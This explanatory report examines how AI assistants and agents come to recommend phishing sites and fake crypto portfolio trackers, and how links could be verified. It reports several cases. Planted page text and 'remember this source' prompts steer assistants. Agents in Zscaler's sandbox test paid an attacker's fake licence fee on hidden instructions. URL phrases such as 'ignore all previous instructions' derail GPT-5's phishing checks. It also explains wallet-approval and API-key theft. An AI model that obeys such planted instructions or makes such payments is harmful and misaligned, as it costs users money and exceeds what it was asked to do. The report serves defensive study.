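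Netcraft reports that GitBook, a service companies use to publish product documentation, hosted more than 17,000 AI-written phishing pages aimed at crypto users. Many of the pages looked like genuine documentation or support sites. Netcraft describes them as well suited to AI systems, but it doesn't report how often assistants recommended them.

Podqi's shopping questions may be a better guide for requests to compare several trackers, because in both cases the user hasn't named one correct site. But a counterfeit handbag shop isn't much like a fake tracker, so the 9% figure shouldn't be applied to trackers.

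Users can't settle the matter by trying a few questions themselves. If 1.7% of answers contain a malicious link and each answer is independent, the chance of seeing none in 100 answers is

$$(1 - 0.017)^{100} \approx 0.18$$

Someone could ask 100 times, see only safe links and still be using a product with the error rate Netcraft found. A proper test of portfolio trackers would need thousands of answers covering many services, including small ones.

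### Whether the attackers were targeting AI

Netcraft treats its 2026 results as evidence that attackers can exploit GEO, and it expects them to do so more. But the results don't establish that anyone wrote the malicious pages for AI. Netcraft doesn't describe analyzing the pages' text, and it acknowledges that basic phishing campaigns sometimes work on assistants. A phishing page that ranks well in a search could appear in an answer without any GEO.

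A study from September 2026 comes closer to linking bad answers to deliberate manipulation. Three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, investigated a campaign known as Dark Sourcery. They built a system that checked answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, along with the sources behind them. The system flagged an attack only if the answer contained a wrong phone number, web address or email address and relied on a source that someone had apparently created to spread false information, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские специалисты выявили кампанию внедрения фальшивых контактных данных в ИИ-платформы* (2026).

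The researchers found attacks on customers of 374 brands, including the banks Chase, Citi and Wells Fargo. Most of the examples involve fake support numbers, but the assistants also gave out fake login pages. The scammers had spread tens of thousands of malicious pages and files across social media, blogs, and government and university websites. They often wrote about stressful situations, such as a blocked bank account, in which people are likely to call the number right away.

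This is better evidence of manipulation than Netcraft's because it connects the false answer to a planted source. But planted phone numbers aren't necessarily aimed at AI. Gizmodo notes that con artists have planted fake customer service numbers in Google Search for years, so the same pages could target both search users and AI systems. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) does report one sign of adaptation, which is that the scammers put emojis and special characters into the phone numbers to get past filters, while AI systems could still read them.

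The count of 374 brands shows that the problem is widespread, but it doesn't measure how likely a person is to get a false number. Answers varied from one search to the next, and most attacks did not reappear every time the researchers repeated a query.

According to Globes, OpenAI closed the researchers' report because the findings were "not reproducible", and Google classed misleading AI answers as outside the scope of its vulnerability reward program. Reproducibility is a poor test for an error that appears in only some answers. If 1 in 20 people who asked a question got a false number, a tester who asked it ten times would still see no false number about 60% of the time.

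Other evidence shows what scammers are trying to do, but not that it works. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a phishing site that posed as the betting service 1win. Text in the page's footer called it 1win's official site in India and the only trusted source. This claim is similar to the one on the fake DeBank page, but the attacker left it visible and relied on people not reading footers.

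Unit 42 classes the footer as an indirect prompt injection. It may be one, but a scammer might use the same words just to reassure human visitors. Unit 42 rates such attacks by what the attacker seems to want, partly because it has limited information about which techniques succeed. So the 1win case doesn't show that any assistant recommended the site.

### Recommendations planted in an assistant's memory

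Microsoft found a way to influence recommendations that doesn't depend on search. Some companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, which open the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains instructions to summarize the page, but also to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this to its memory, which carries over between conversations, it may favour the company in later answers.

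The researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. One came from a financial blog and was meant to make the assistant remember the blog as "the go-to source for Crypto and Finance related topics". Another promoted a domain easily confused with a well-known website.

Every case involved a real business, and Microsoft found no scammers using the method. Microsoft gives a hypothetical example of a small business that fails after putting its reserves into cryptocurrency on a poisoned assistant's advice. The prompts' effect varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft, which sells both an assistant and security software, says some previously reported behaviours no longer worked in Copilot.

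Still, a scammer could easily copy the method, because free tools generate the buttons. A prompt could tell the assistant to remember a false login address for DeBank, and the attacker wouldn't need to get a page into search results. The instruction would arrive as if the user had typed it, so a model trained to ignore orders in web pages might still follow it. Even after the fake site had disappeared from search results, the false address could stay in memory until the user found and deleted it.

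Microsoft also points out that many of the sites had comment sections. An assistant that has learned to trust a blog might also trust the comments on it, which anyone can write. A scammer could then benefit from a memory that an honest company had planted.

### From a bad link to a loss

To be harmed, a person has to see the bad link, click it and then hand over money or information. The chance of a loss per question is

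$$\Pr[\text{loss}] = \Pr[\text{shown}] \times \Pr[\text{click} \mid \text{shown}] \times \Pr[\text{loss} \mid \text{click}]$$

If an assistant shows a malicious link in 1.7% of answers, 20% of people who see one click it, and 10% of those who click lose something, then 34 out of every 100,000 questions would end in a loss. The 1.7% was measured, but the click and loss rates are made up, and neither Netcraft nor Podqi measured them.

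*‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, from the British consumer protection body National Trading Standards, cites data from Ask Silver, a free service that checks possible scams. Copies of legitimate shops were getting hundreds of visitors a day through AI recommendations. The copies take payment for products that never arrive, so some visitors probably lost money, but we can't tell how many from the number of visits.

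One of Ask Silver's examples is Russell & Bromley, a British retailer that went into administration, a form of insolvency, in January 2026. Its rival Next took it over, and the official website disappeared. Futurism reports that ChatGPT recommended fake Russell & Bromley sites to people who asked for the brand's popular bags. Ask Silver's Anna Jones suggested that scammers might have poisoned the underlying model.

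A simpler explanation is that the fakes no longer had to compete with the official site, so an assistant searching for the brand could have found them without any special manipulation. The same could happen when a portfolio tracker shuts down or changes its name. Former users would keep looking for it, and the only login page available could be a scammer's.

At least one journalist, Caswell (2026), describes being scammed this way while shopping for a bathing suit, in *I used ChatGPT to shop online*. One case shows that the harm can happen, but not how common it is.

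In the closest crypto case, Netcraft found a fake programming interface called SolanaApis, which imitated a real one that programs use to communicate with the Solana blockchain. Developers who built it into their projects unknowingly sent transactions to the attacker's wallet. The attacker promoted it through tutorials, forum answers and dozens of GitHub repositories, using accounts with detailed fake profiles to look credible. Netcraft believes the attacker wanted AI coding assistants to suggest it.

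At least five developers had copied the malicious code into their own public projects, and some of those projects showed signs that the developer had used AI coding tools. But the developers could have found the code through a tutorial or an ordinary search, and Netcraft doesn't show that an assistant suggested it to any of them. Netcraft also doesn't report how much money they lost.

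## What a user of portfolio and crypto tools can lose

Someone who reaches a fake portfolio tracker may lose nothing at all, or may lose everything in a wallet. It depends on what they type, sign or install there. The table runs roughly from the least harmful case to the worst:

| What the visitor hands over | What the attacker can do | Can the visitor undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A public address | See the holdings and try to link them to a person | No, but the funds stay put |
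| An account password | Use the account, and any other with the same password | Partly, by changing it quickly |
| A wallet connection and a signed login message | See balances, ask for more signatures, perhaps log in elsewhere as the visitor | Mostly |
| A token approval | Take the approved tokens, now or later | Only before the theft |
| An exchange API key | Read, trade or withdraw, depending on the key | Deleting the key stops further use |
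| A recovery phrase | Take everything in every account made from it | No, the wallet is lost for good |
| A software installation | Steal passwords and recovery phrases, or replace the wallet software | Rarely in full |

### A public address

A tracker that has only a public address can show the holdings but can't move them, according to *Why can't I sign with a "Watch-only" address?*, a help article for DeBank's own wallet, Rabby. Zerion, which makes a competing tracker and wallet, says that nothing links blockchain data to a name or email address by default. A fake tracker can create that link by asking for an email address at sign-up. If the visitor adds several wallets to one portfolio, the attacker also learns that the wallets probably belong to the same person. The visitor can't take this information back, and moving the funds to a new address leaves a public record of the transfer.

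A list of wallets with contact details would help an attacker decide whom to target. CertiK (2026), a blockchain security company, reports that phishing has shifted from broad campaigns towards fewer attacks on people and organisations that control a lot of money. Attackers can also use an address in ways that take less effort. Rabby's *Best practices for staying safe in Web3* describes scammers who send wallets worthless tokens with names like "Claim your $1,000 reward" and links to malicious apps.

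A fake tracker can show visitors their real balances. DeBank's *Open API* documents a paid service that returns an address's balances, transaction history and existing approvals. A scammer could display figures from a service like this, so a correct balance is no evidence that a site is genuine. The scammer could also use the data to see which tokens are worth stealing. The service's terms name the company behind it as DeBank Global Pte. Ltd. of Singapore, so the "DeBank Global" label on the fake DeBank site probably came from the real company's name.

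### Why "it only tracks" gives little protection

A portfolio tracker can't lose your money if it is honest and has only your public address. But the people running a fake tracker can ask for anything, and what they can take depends on what you grant, whatever the site claims to do.

People also expect a tracker to ask for more than an address. Trackers routinely ask users to sign a login message, and those that cover exchange accounts ask for keys to those accounts. An offer to install a wallet would also look normal on a DeBank page, since DeBank makes one.

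Even a genuine "sign in with DeBank" button would be easy to abuse. DeBank's *Integration* describes a service that lets people sign in to other companies' apps through DeBank. With the user's permission, an app gets read-only access to their account name and picture, their on-chain portfolio and their social data. A fake sign-in page could look identical but ask for a signature that moves funds.

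Some trackers use an ordinary account with an email address and password. An attacker who gets the password can see whatever the account shows and may be able to use any exchange connections stored in it. A browser wallet's password normally unlocks only the copy of the wallet on the owner's device, so it is of little use by itself to someone without access to that device.

### How one signature can hand over tokens

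Connecting a wallet to a site doesn't move funds. According to wallet maker MetaMask's *How to revoke smart contract allowances/token approvals*, a connected site can see the address and token balances and may be able to propose transactions. It can't carry out those transactions itself because the owner has to sign them.

A plain login signature doesn't move funds either. Kraken's *Self-hosted wallet verification with digital signature* describes one that the exchange uses to check that a customer controls an address. A thief could still copy the login request from the real tracker, get the visitor to sign it on the fake one, and log in to the real site as the visitor. That would expose the account but not the funds.

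Token approvals are much more dangerous. Most tokens on Ethereum are smart contracts, programs on the blockchain that record who owns what. An approval lets another address move some of the owner's tokens. Decentralised exchanges need approvals to take the tokens a customer is selling, so DeFi users sign approvals routinely.

A fake tracker could abuse this as follows:

1. The visitor connects a wallet and clicks "log in".
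2. The site sends a signature request that is really an approval, with the attacker as the party allowed to move the tokens.
3. The visitor signs it.
4. The attacker transfers the tokens to another wallet, which requires no further signature from the owner.

Many approvals have no upper limit. Rabby's *How to revoke approvals* warns that an unlimited approval also covers tokens of the same type that arrive later, so someone with an empty wallet isn't necessarily safe.

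An ordinary approval is a blockchain transaction. The network fee the owner pays for it is a small clue that the request is not just a login. A newer kind of approval, called a permit, lacks this clue because the owner only signs a message, which is free. Whoever holds the signature can submit it to the blockchain later.

This suits thieves, according to MetaMask's *Signature phishing*, because signing leaves no record on the blockchain and the signature can remain valid for weeks. Someone could log in to a fake tracker, see the right balances, lose nothing at first and conclude that the site is safe. By the time the tokens disappear, they may have used hundreds of other sites and have no idea which site was responsible.

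Disconnecting a wallet leaves every approval in force. The owner has to revoke each one with another transaction, which usually costs a fee. Revoking can't bring back stolen tokens, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of Revoke.cash, a service that lists and cancels approvals. A hardware wallet, a separate device that stores the keys, doesn't protect against this kind of theft because the thief never needs the keys.

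A permit that the thief hasn't used yet is harder to deal with, because an approval checker may find no record of it on the blockchain. For Permit2, a widely used permit system, MetaMask's more drastic suggestion is to move the tokens to another account, which works because the signature covers only the account that signed it.

An ordinary approval covers a single token on a single network, so a thief normally needs several to empty a varied portfolio. But a 2025 upgrade to Ethereum introduced EIP-7702, a feature that can bundle many operations into one signature. Scam Sniffer, which tracks wallet phishing, recorded two large thefts in August 2025 that used it and totaled $2.54 million.

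### Exchange keys

Blockchain trackers can't show what a customer holds inside an exchange such as Binance or Kraken. To include those holdings, the customer usually gives the tracker an API key, a credential that lets a program use the account. The customer chooses what the key permits.

A read-only API key for an exchange account exposes its balances and trading history. This is a bigger loss of privacy than revealing a public wallet address, because exchange accounts aren't public. A key with withdrawal rights can let the attacker withdraw the funds.

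An attacker who steals a key that allows trading but not withdrawals can still take the victim's money through a bad trade. Suppose the attacker owns 10,000 units of an obscure token that normally sells for $1. The attacker offers them at $5 each and uses the stolen key to make the victim's account buy them all. The victim has then paid $50,000 for tokens worth $10,000, and the attacker has made about $40,000.

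The documented theft closest to the fake-tracker case involved 3Commas, a service that runs automated trading on customers' exchange accounts. In late 2022, someone leaked API keys that customers had given the company. TechRadar's *Crypto platform 3Commas confirms major API breach, FBI to investigate* reports that the leak contained 10,000 keys, a tenth of a larger set. 3Commas warned that attackers might use the data to make unauthorised trades.

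According to Blockworks' *Crypto Trading Bot Platform 3Commas Rocked By Critical API Leak*, the researcher ZachXBT confirmed 44 thefts worth $14.8 million, an average of about $336,000 each. Before 3Commas confirmed the leak, it had called screenshots of the leaked API keys fake. 3Commas and Binance both refused to reimburse one user, saying nobody could verify whether the key had been stolen.

These customers had connected their accounts to the real 3Commas, so checking the web address would not have protected them. The operator of a fake tracker would get keys more easily, because they wouldn't have to steal them from another company's system.

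Exchanges limit the damage by accepting a key only from particular IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on the internet. Binance makes many keys without this restriction read-only by default, and requires the restriction before a key can withdraw funds. According to Kraken's developer documentation, IP restrictions are enough to prevent almost all misuse of a leaked key.

Restricting a key to certain IP addresses protects customers if a thief steals the key from an honest tracker. It does much less against a spoofed tracker, because the visitor would probably copy the permitted addresses from the fake site's setup instructions. A list of approved withdrawal addresses, which Binance.US offers, should work better as long as the attacker can't add an address to it, but it wouldn't stop bad trades.

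### Recovery phrases and downloads

A recovery phrase, also called a seed phrase, is a list of words from which wallet software can recreate the private keys. No tracker needs it to display a portfolio. Anyone who has the phrase can load the wallet on their own device and move the funds. *I was scammed*, from the wallet maker Phantom, treats sharing the phrase even once as giving away full access.

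The owner can't change the phrase like a password, so they have to create a new wallet and move whatever is left before the thief does. Thieves often make this harder with a "sweeper", a program that takes any ether as soon as it arrives, including ether the owner sends to pay the fee for moving tokens on Ethereum. Revoking approvals doesn't help, because the thief can sign new ones.

The pattern of a theft can indicate which of these happened. If a single token disappears from one network, an approval is a likely cause. If tokens disappear from several blockchains or addresses, Revoke.cash considers a leaked recovery phrase more likely. Malware is one of the most common causes of such leaks, since a downloaded program can search the computer for wallet data.

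*Fake AI trading agent steals crypto wallet passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a campaign that the computer maker HP caught between April and June. The campaign's site, tradingclaw[.]pro, promised an AI agent that would trade crypto around the clock.

The download included a genuine program signed by Microsoft, which got it past a Windows reputation check. When the victim ran that program, it loaded a malicious file from the same folder. The malware then looked for seven browser wallets, including MetaMask, Coinbase Wallet and Phantom. If it found one, it closed the browser and replaced the wallet with a malicious copy. When the victim next typed their password, the copy sent it to the attacker, who could then control the funds.

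So a victim can open the wallet they have used for years and still give the password to a thief. Uninstalling the fake trading agent may not remove the altered wallet. The safest response is to create a new wallet on a clean device and move the funds there.

HP describes the targets as people who download AI agents from search results or ads. A search agent could plausibly recommend such a site too, especially to someone who asks for an automated trading tool with no particular company in mind.

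### How much people lose to wallet phishing

Scam Sniffer publishes yearly estimates of losses to wallet drainers, which are kits that phishing sites use to get harmful signatures from visitors and take their assets. The figures cover Ethereum and compatible networks:

| Year | Losses | Victims | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $295 million | 324,000 | $910 |
| 2024 | $494 million | 332,000 | $1,488 |
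| 2025 | $83.85 million | 106,106 | $790 |

The average for 2025 is higher than what most victims lost. Eleven thefts of at least $1 million made up $22.98 million of the total. Leaving them out, and counting each as one victim, gives

$$\frac{83.85 - 22.98}{106{,}106 - 11} \text{ million dollars} \approx \$574$$

The largest theft, of $6.5 million in September, used a permit signature. Permits of various kinds accounted for 38% of the losses in those eleven cases.

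It isn't clear how much safer users became in 2025. Losses fell by 83%, but Scam Sniffer suggests that some attackers may have moved to methods its data misses, such as stealing private keys. Its estimate of losses is also a lower bound because it includes only activity the company can trace.

CertiK reports much higher losses than Scam Sniffer because it counts phishing more broadly. It puts phishing losses for the first half of 2026 at $366.3 million, down 10.8% from a year earlier. That implies about $411 million for the first half of 2025, whereas Scam Sniffer's figure for the same six months is $39.7 million. Adding the two companies' totals or combining them in one trend line would therefore be a mistake.

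Four attacks accounted for about 85% of the phishing losses CertiK recorded for 2026. The other 59 incidents averaged roughly $930,000, so the data mostly cover large thefts and are little help in estimating what a typical tracker user could lose.

These statistics cover all the ways people reach a scam, including ads, messages and ordinary searches. Neither company reports how many victims followed a link from an AI assistant, so the totals can't be used to estimate losses from AI recommendations.

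Victims can rarely get a theft reversed. MetaMask's *I've been hacked or scammed (unauthorized transactions on my account)* states that the company can't reverse transactions or restore funds. Still, CertiK counts $115.3 million frozen or returned in the first half of 2026, about 9% of all the losses it recorded, including hacks. It doesn't break this figure down by the size of the victim.

### Losses without theft

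A tracker can also cost someone money by showing the wrong numbers. Anyone can check token balances on the blockchain, but the dollar values depend on prices that the tracker supplies.

An AI agent can misreport a portfolio even when its data comes from a legitimate tracker. In DeBank's data service, a price of 0 means that no price is available. Suppose someone holds $8,000 in ether and $4,000 in a small token that DeBank has no price for. An agent that reads the 0 literally would report a portfolio of $8,000 instead of $12,000, and might tell the owner that the token had become worthless.

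False prices are riskier for people who have borrowed money. In DeFi lending, the borrower deposits assets as collateral, and others can sell or claim some of it if it becomes worth too little compared with the loan. Suppose someone owes $7,000 and this happens once the debt exceeds 80% of the collateral's value. The collateral must then be worth at least

$$\frac{\$7{,}000}{0.8} = \$8{,}750$$

If a borrower's collateral has fallen in value to $8,800 but a fake tracker shows $10,000, the borrower sees a comfortable margin and has no reason to add more. They could then lose part of the collateral if its value falls slightly further.

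A scammer may gain little from that particular loss. They could profit more by using false figures to get the user's signature, for example with a warning that a loan is about to fail and a button to "protect" it. False figures could also make a token the scammer is selling look valuable. There appears to be no published case of a fake tracker doing any of this after an AI agent recommended it. But a person who reads only the agent's summary is less likely to notice that something on the site looks wrong.

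### An agent that can pay

In the cases so far, the user had to sign or install something. But an agent with its own means of payment can lose money without the user visiting the fake site. Zscaler tested this with the payment scam it found alongside the fake DeBank site.

The scam begins when a coding agent looks for help with requests-secure-v2, the fake Python library. The attacker's site looks like the library's documentation. The attacker uses hidden text and structured data to claim that a particular error means the developer needs a $3 licence key, and to explain how to buy one. The agent can pay by card through a Stripe link or send about 0.0012 ether to the attacker's wallet. After a crypto payment, the site generates a fake key, so the agent may think it has solved the problem and move on.

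Zscaler ran its test in a sandbox with no real money. It told its agent to help developers and decide for itself when to use its tools, including the payment tool. Four of the 26 models made the payment: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and two older Llama models from Meta (3.2 90B Vision and 3.3 70B).

None of these four models accepted the fake DeBank site, though two others did. The lack of overlap could easily be due to chance, since picking the failing models at random for each test would produce no overlap 71% of the time.

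Zscaler set no spending limit because it wanted to measure the maximum exposure. Many limits would allow a $3 payment, so this probably made little difference. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attacker may have chosen such small amounts to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts. Requiring human approval might catch the payment, but a busy developer could easily approve $3 for what looks like a licence. The site also shows the payment options to human visitors.

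There is no evidence that a real agent ever paid the fee. The attacker's wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the fee, and Zscaler suspects they came from earlier attacks. The wallet's records wouldn't show card payments made through Stripe, so victims could still have paid that way.

The loss from one payment is trivial, but losses could become serious if an agent encounters the scam repeatedly, a company runs thousands of agents, or a bolder attacker asks for more. People who use agents for investment research might encounter similar sites, since the same GitHub account links to domains such as market-insight-global[.]com and digital-asset-mart[.]org. SC Media reports that some of the related sites charge agents for market analyses.

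### When the wrong address stays

A single bad answer can harm the user only while they are acting on it. If they ask again later, the agent may run a new search and find the real site. But if the agent has stored the wrong address, it may repeat the error without searching.

An agent can store an address in several places:

- Memory: the assistant saves "the user's portfolio tracker is at this address" and sees the note in later conversations.
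- Working notes: a research agent writes the address into a file and a later task starts from that file.
- A document index: someone adds the agent's report to a company's collection, and an AI system retrieves it when a colleague asks about DeBank.

A stored note may look more trustworthy than the page it came from. A fake tracker's page can contain strange claims and hidden instructions that a model can detect as suspicious. A note that reads "DeBank login" followed by an address has none of these warning signs, and it appears to come from the user's own records. The agent will have a harder time detecting the error later unless the note also records the address's source.

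The number of wrong answers depends on what the assistant stores. Suppose 1,000 people each ask for a login address 50 times, and 1.7% of fresh searches return a wrong one. That rate is only illustrative and comes from Netcraft's measurement of how often answers about large banks and shops contained a malicious link.

Without memory, the assistant would give about 850 wrong answers, spread over roughly 576 people. If it saved the first address it found and always reused it, it would still give about 850 wrong answers on average, but they would all go to the same 17 people, who would get the wrong address every time. The other 983 would be safe from later poisoned searches because the assistant would have stored the right address.

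The outcome is much worse if the assistant stores only wrong addresses. This could happen if genuine pages never ask an assistant to remember anything but the attacker's page does. Each person would then get the wrong address from the first bad search onwards, and the expected number of wrong answers per person would be

$$\sum_{k=1}^{50}\left(1 - 0.983^k\right) \approx 16.7$$

or about 16,700 in total, nearly 20 times as many as without memory. This is an extreme case, since it assumes that the assistant saves every wrong address, always reuses it and never checks it.

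It is also unclear how often any of this happens, since Zscaler raised the possibility without testing it.

If one employee's agent adds a report containing the fake address to a shared document index, anyone who searches the index could receive the address, even if they never encountered the original page. Fully removing the address would require deleting the report from the index and correcting every assistant that had saved the address, including the employee's own.

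## Checking that a site belongs to the service it names

An agent can get a wrong address from a new search or from its own stored notes. In both cases, it can catch the error by checking who the address belongs to before giving it to the user. For example, it can check whether a domain belongs to DeBank. Confirming this doesn't establish that DeBank is honest, accurate or worth using, since a company can run a bad service on its own domain. Nor does a polished, well-reviewed page show that the domain is DeBank's, because an impostor's page can have both qualities.

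For an established service, identity is the easier question because the answer is a fact that an agent can look up. The argument for a match runs as follows:

1. The service has a correct address.
2. The agent gets that address from a channel the attacker can't write to.
3. The candidate site has the same registrable domain as that address, or the official site vouches for it.
4. So the candidate belongs to the service.

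An address obtained this way is known to be good, so a reader can check other addresses against it. When Zscaler gave the models the official DeBank site, none accepted the fake one, but the test was too small to show much.

An attack can make any of the three premises false. A service may no longer have a correct address, as when Russell & Bromley's official website disappeared. If a company lets its domain expire, a scammer can buy it, and every list that still contains the old address will point to the scammer.

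An attacker can also tamper with the source used for the check. If the agent finds the "official" address through another web search, it is relying on the same open web that produced the suspicious page. A model's memory is harder to tamper with at short notice, but it is incomplete. *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* asked models to list exactly 50 domains for each of 36 brands. The best model got 82% right on average, and the models did much worse on companies with few public domains, such as Fastly and Roblox, for which they made up plausible names. Asking for exactly 50 encourages guessing, so models are probably more reliable about a company's main address.

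Finally, an attacker can exploit careless checking of a site's address. PhishDestroy, a project that reports phishing sites, lists a DeBank imitation at "debank.com-connect-v2-app-api[.]com". Someone who reads only the start of that address, or a program that only checks whether it contains "debank.com", will accept it.

### Signals that don't establish identity

A site's text, title and structured data are all its operator's own testimony, including the fake DeBank page's claim that debank.com published it.

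In *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how a site's own claims affect the answers of a live product, Perplexity. They published a website about an invented subject, and about three weeks later published an imitation with a different domain ending. They added "(Official Website)" to the imitation's title and wrote on it that the original was untrustworthy. When they asked Perplexity about the subject using eight different models, it treated the imitation as the authentic source and warned against the original every time. No outside source covered the subject, so the models had only the two sites' claims to use, as might happen with a newly launched tracker.

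An encryption certificate, which lets a browser set up a secure connection, doesn't show that a site belongs to the service it names either. It normally proves only that whoever runs the site controls the domain, so the owner of debank[.]auction can get a valid one for that address. Luo, Peng and colleagues collected known malicious addresses and kept only sites that still loaded and had valid certificates. After they removed links to services such as cloud storage, 791 were left.

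A reputable host name can also mislead. The fake Wells Fargo page on Google Sites had an address under google.com, but Google's reputation doesn't make a stranger's page on its servers trustworthy. Phishers use free hosting often enough that *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) analyses it separately from the domains they register.

### A procedure for checking a link

An agent could run the following check before it gives anyone a login or download link:

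1. Take the service's name from the user's question.
2. Look up its address in at least two independent registries.
3. Reduce the official address and the candidate to their registrable domains, and compare them exactly.
4. Check when someone registered the candidate, and whether it is on any blocklist.
5. If the domains differ, check whether the official site links to the candidate.
6. If the question is still open, withhold the link and tell the user why.

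The agent should take the service's name from the user, because an attacker can influence a name taken from the page and so lead the agent to compare the site's address with the wrong company's. Koide and colleagues hid text in imitation login pages and asked models which brand each page represented. The hidden text corrupted GPT-5's answer in 5 of 40 cases, sometimes by getting it to name an organisation that didn't exist.

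The registries need to be independent because errors spread by copying. Suppose each of two registries has a 1% chance of listing a false address for some service. If they make their errors independently, the chance that both are wrong is

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

or 1 in 10,000, and the chance that they agree on the same false address is lower still. If one simply copies the other, the chance stays at 1 in 100.

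Ordinary code should do the comparison. A program can extract the registrable domain with a public list of the endings under which people register names, which it needs because some endings, such as ".co.uk", have two parts. The results for DeBank would be:

| Address | Registrable domain | Match with debank.com |
|---|---|---|
| login.debank.com (an illustration) | debank.com | Yes |
| debank[.]auction | debank[.]auction | No |
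| debank.com-connect-v2-app-api[.]com | com-connect-v2-app-api[.]com | No |

Language models are less reliable at this because the words in an address can sway them. Koide and colleagues left phishing pages unchanged but put phrases such as "security training" or "ignore all previous instructions" in their web addresses. With a simple prompt, these phrases stopped GPT-5 from correctly flagging the page in 20% of cases and Grok 4 Fast in 33.5%. Some of those failures were refusals or broken output, which also left the page unflagged.

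A recent registration date or a blocklist entry can be a reason to distrust a site, but an old domain or the lack of an entry shouldn't count as evidence that the site is genuine. Scammers can buy an old domain or hack an established site, and blocklists don't include a fake site until someone reports it.

The link in step 5 has to go from the official site to the candidate, because any fake can link to debank.com. It also has to be in a part of the official site that the company writes, such as its menu or footer, since a stranger could post a link in a comment.

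### Running the check on five sites

When a user asks for DeBank, the registries list debank.com as its domain. The fake DeBank site has a different registrable domain, so the agent rejects it and gives the user debank.com, unless debank.com links to the fake site. The hidden instructions and invented trust score don't affect the outcome because the agent never has to judge the page's contents.

The fake Wells Fargo page was on a free host and had the registrable domain google.com, so comparing it with the bank's domain reveals the fake. The other signals would work badly here because google.com is decades old and no blocklist could block all of it. The comparison is harder when the genuine service also uses a shared host, as many small projects do for their documentation. The agent then has to match the full address, including the part that identifies the account.

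Companies own many genuine domains that look fake. *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* gives google-web.com and paypal-prepaid.com as examples. Similarly, a user who asks for DeBank's wallet should end up at the website of Rabby, whose domain doesn't contain the word "DeBank". That domain won't match DeBank's, so the agent has to find a link from debank.com or a separate registry entry for Rabby. If it finds neither, it will withhold a correct link.

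**A new tracker in no registry.** Suppose someone asks about Tallybrook, the invented tracker from the earlier examples, a month after its launch. The agent finds no reference to check the site against, so it can't confirm that the site is Tallybrook's. If two sites claim the name, registration dates could help. In the Perplexity experiment, preferring the older site would have given the right answer. But a scammer who hears about a launch early could register a domain first. Confirming that a site belongs to Tallybrook also wouldn't show that the service is safe.

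In December 2021, attackers added malicious code to the genuine website of BadgerDAO, a DeFi project. Visitors signed token approvals that let the attackers take about $120 million. The procedure would have passed this site because the address was correct. An agent could have caught the problem only from a recent warning or from the approval request itself.

When attackers hack a site to host a fake bank page, the site usually has no connection to the bank. Comparing the site's domain with the bank's catches these pages because the two don't match.

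### Registries and registration records

*Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* notes that no single public registry tracks all the domains that brands own, so an agent has to combine partial sources.

Crypto directories such as CoinGecko, CoinMarketCap and DefiLlama link to the websites of the projects they list. They mainly list coins and DeFi protocols, so a tracker without its own coin could be missing. Projects typically submit their own details, so a scammer can try to list a fake tracker under its own name. Replacing the web address in an established company's entry should be much harder.

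Financial regulators' registers are harder to get into. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, keeps a register of authorised firms and a list of warnings about unauthorised ones, including "clones" that borrow a real firm's details. Both are good for checking banks and brokers. But a tool that only displays public balances may not need authorisation, so its absence from a register is weak evidence against it. Warning lists also lag, as blocklists do, because the regulator has to learn about a clone before listing it.

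Registration records have the best published measurements. These records show when someone registered a domain and sometimes who owns it. In *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?*, models had to decide whether particular domains belonged to particular brands. Without tools, they rejected 74% to 92% of the genuine domains. The best setup gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 both web search and registration lookups:

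| | Model accepted it | Model rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain belonged to the brand | 1,203 | 295 |
| Domain did not belong to the brand | 1 | 1,794 |

The model accepted 1 of 1,795 wrong domains and rejected about 20% of the genuine ones. The improvement came mainly from registration lookups, as search alone helped little. Newer models aren't necessarily better at this. With the same tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted no wrong domains but rejected 43% of the genuine ones.

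There are two reasons to expect worse results in practice. First, the researchers used registration records to decide which domains were genuine, so a model that could look up the same records had access to many of the correct answers. Second, the test brands were among the most impersonated in the world, and such brands tend to keep their records well maintained. Many domain owners hide their details behind a privacy service, and even some of the test brands did, including Cloudflare and Discord.

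If agents started trusting the owner field, scammers could also adapt by entering a name like "DeBank Global" there. Registrars, the companies that sell domains, generally check a buyer's contact details but not the buyer's right to a company's name. The near-perfect precision was measured when squatters had little reason to fake the owner field.

Registration dates are easier to trust than owner names, but they aren't always available. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) covers 690,502 phishing domains. Standard registration records had dates for 62.4% of them, and adding other sources, such as archived lists of active domains, raised this to 76.3%.

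A recent registration date is weak evidence by itself. Interisle (2026), a consulting firm that studies cybercrime, estimates that malicious buyers registered at least 10% of new domains under general endings such as ".com" in 2025, and perhaps close to 20%, which would leave at least 80% to other buyers. A new domain is much more suspicious if it uses the name of a company that has been running for years. Checking the date also won't expose a fake page on a hacked legitimate site, and Lim and colleagues put about a third of their domains in that category.

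### Lists of known brands

Security researchers have used known-good references to detect phishing for years. A detector identifies the brand a page appears to belong to, looks up that brand's domains and flags the page if its domain isn't among them.

Koide and colleagues built a defence that supplies a model with the brand's real domains from such a list. It also tells the model to treat page text as untrusted and checks the format of its answer. They tested it on 25 real phishing sites to which they had added hidden text:

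| Model | Attack success, simple prompt | Attack success, full defence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.0% | 8.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70.2% | 25.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.1% | 20.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 48.0% |

These figures are for the whole package, so they don't show how much the list contributed. Llama 4 Maverick still failed on nearly half of the pages, so giving a model the right reference doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. This is another reason to have code compare the domains and overrule the model when they differ.

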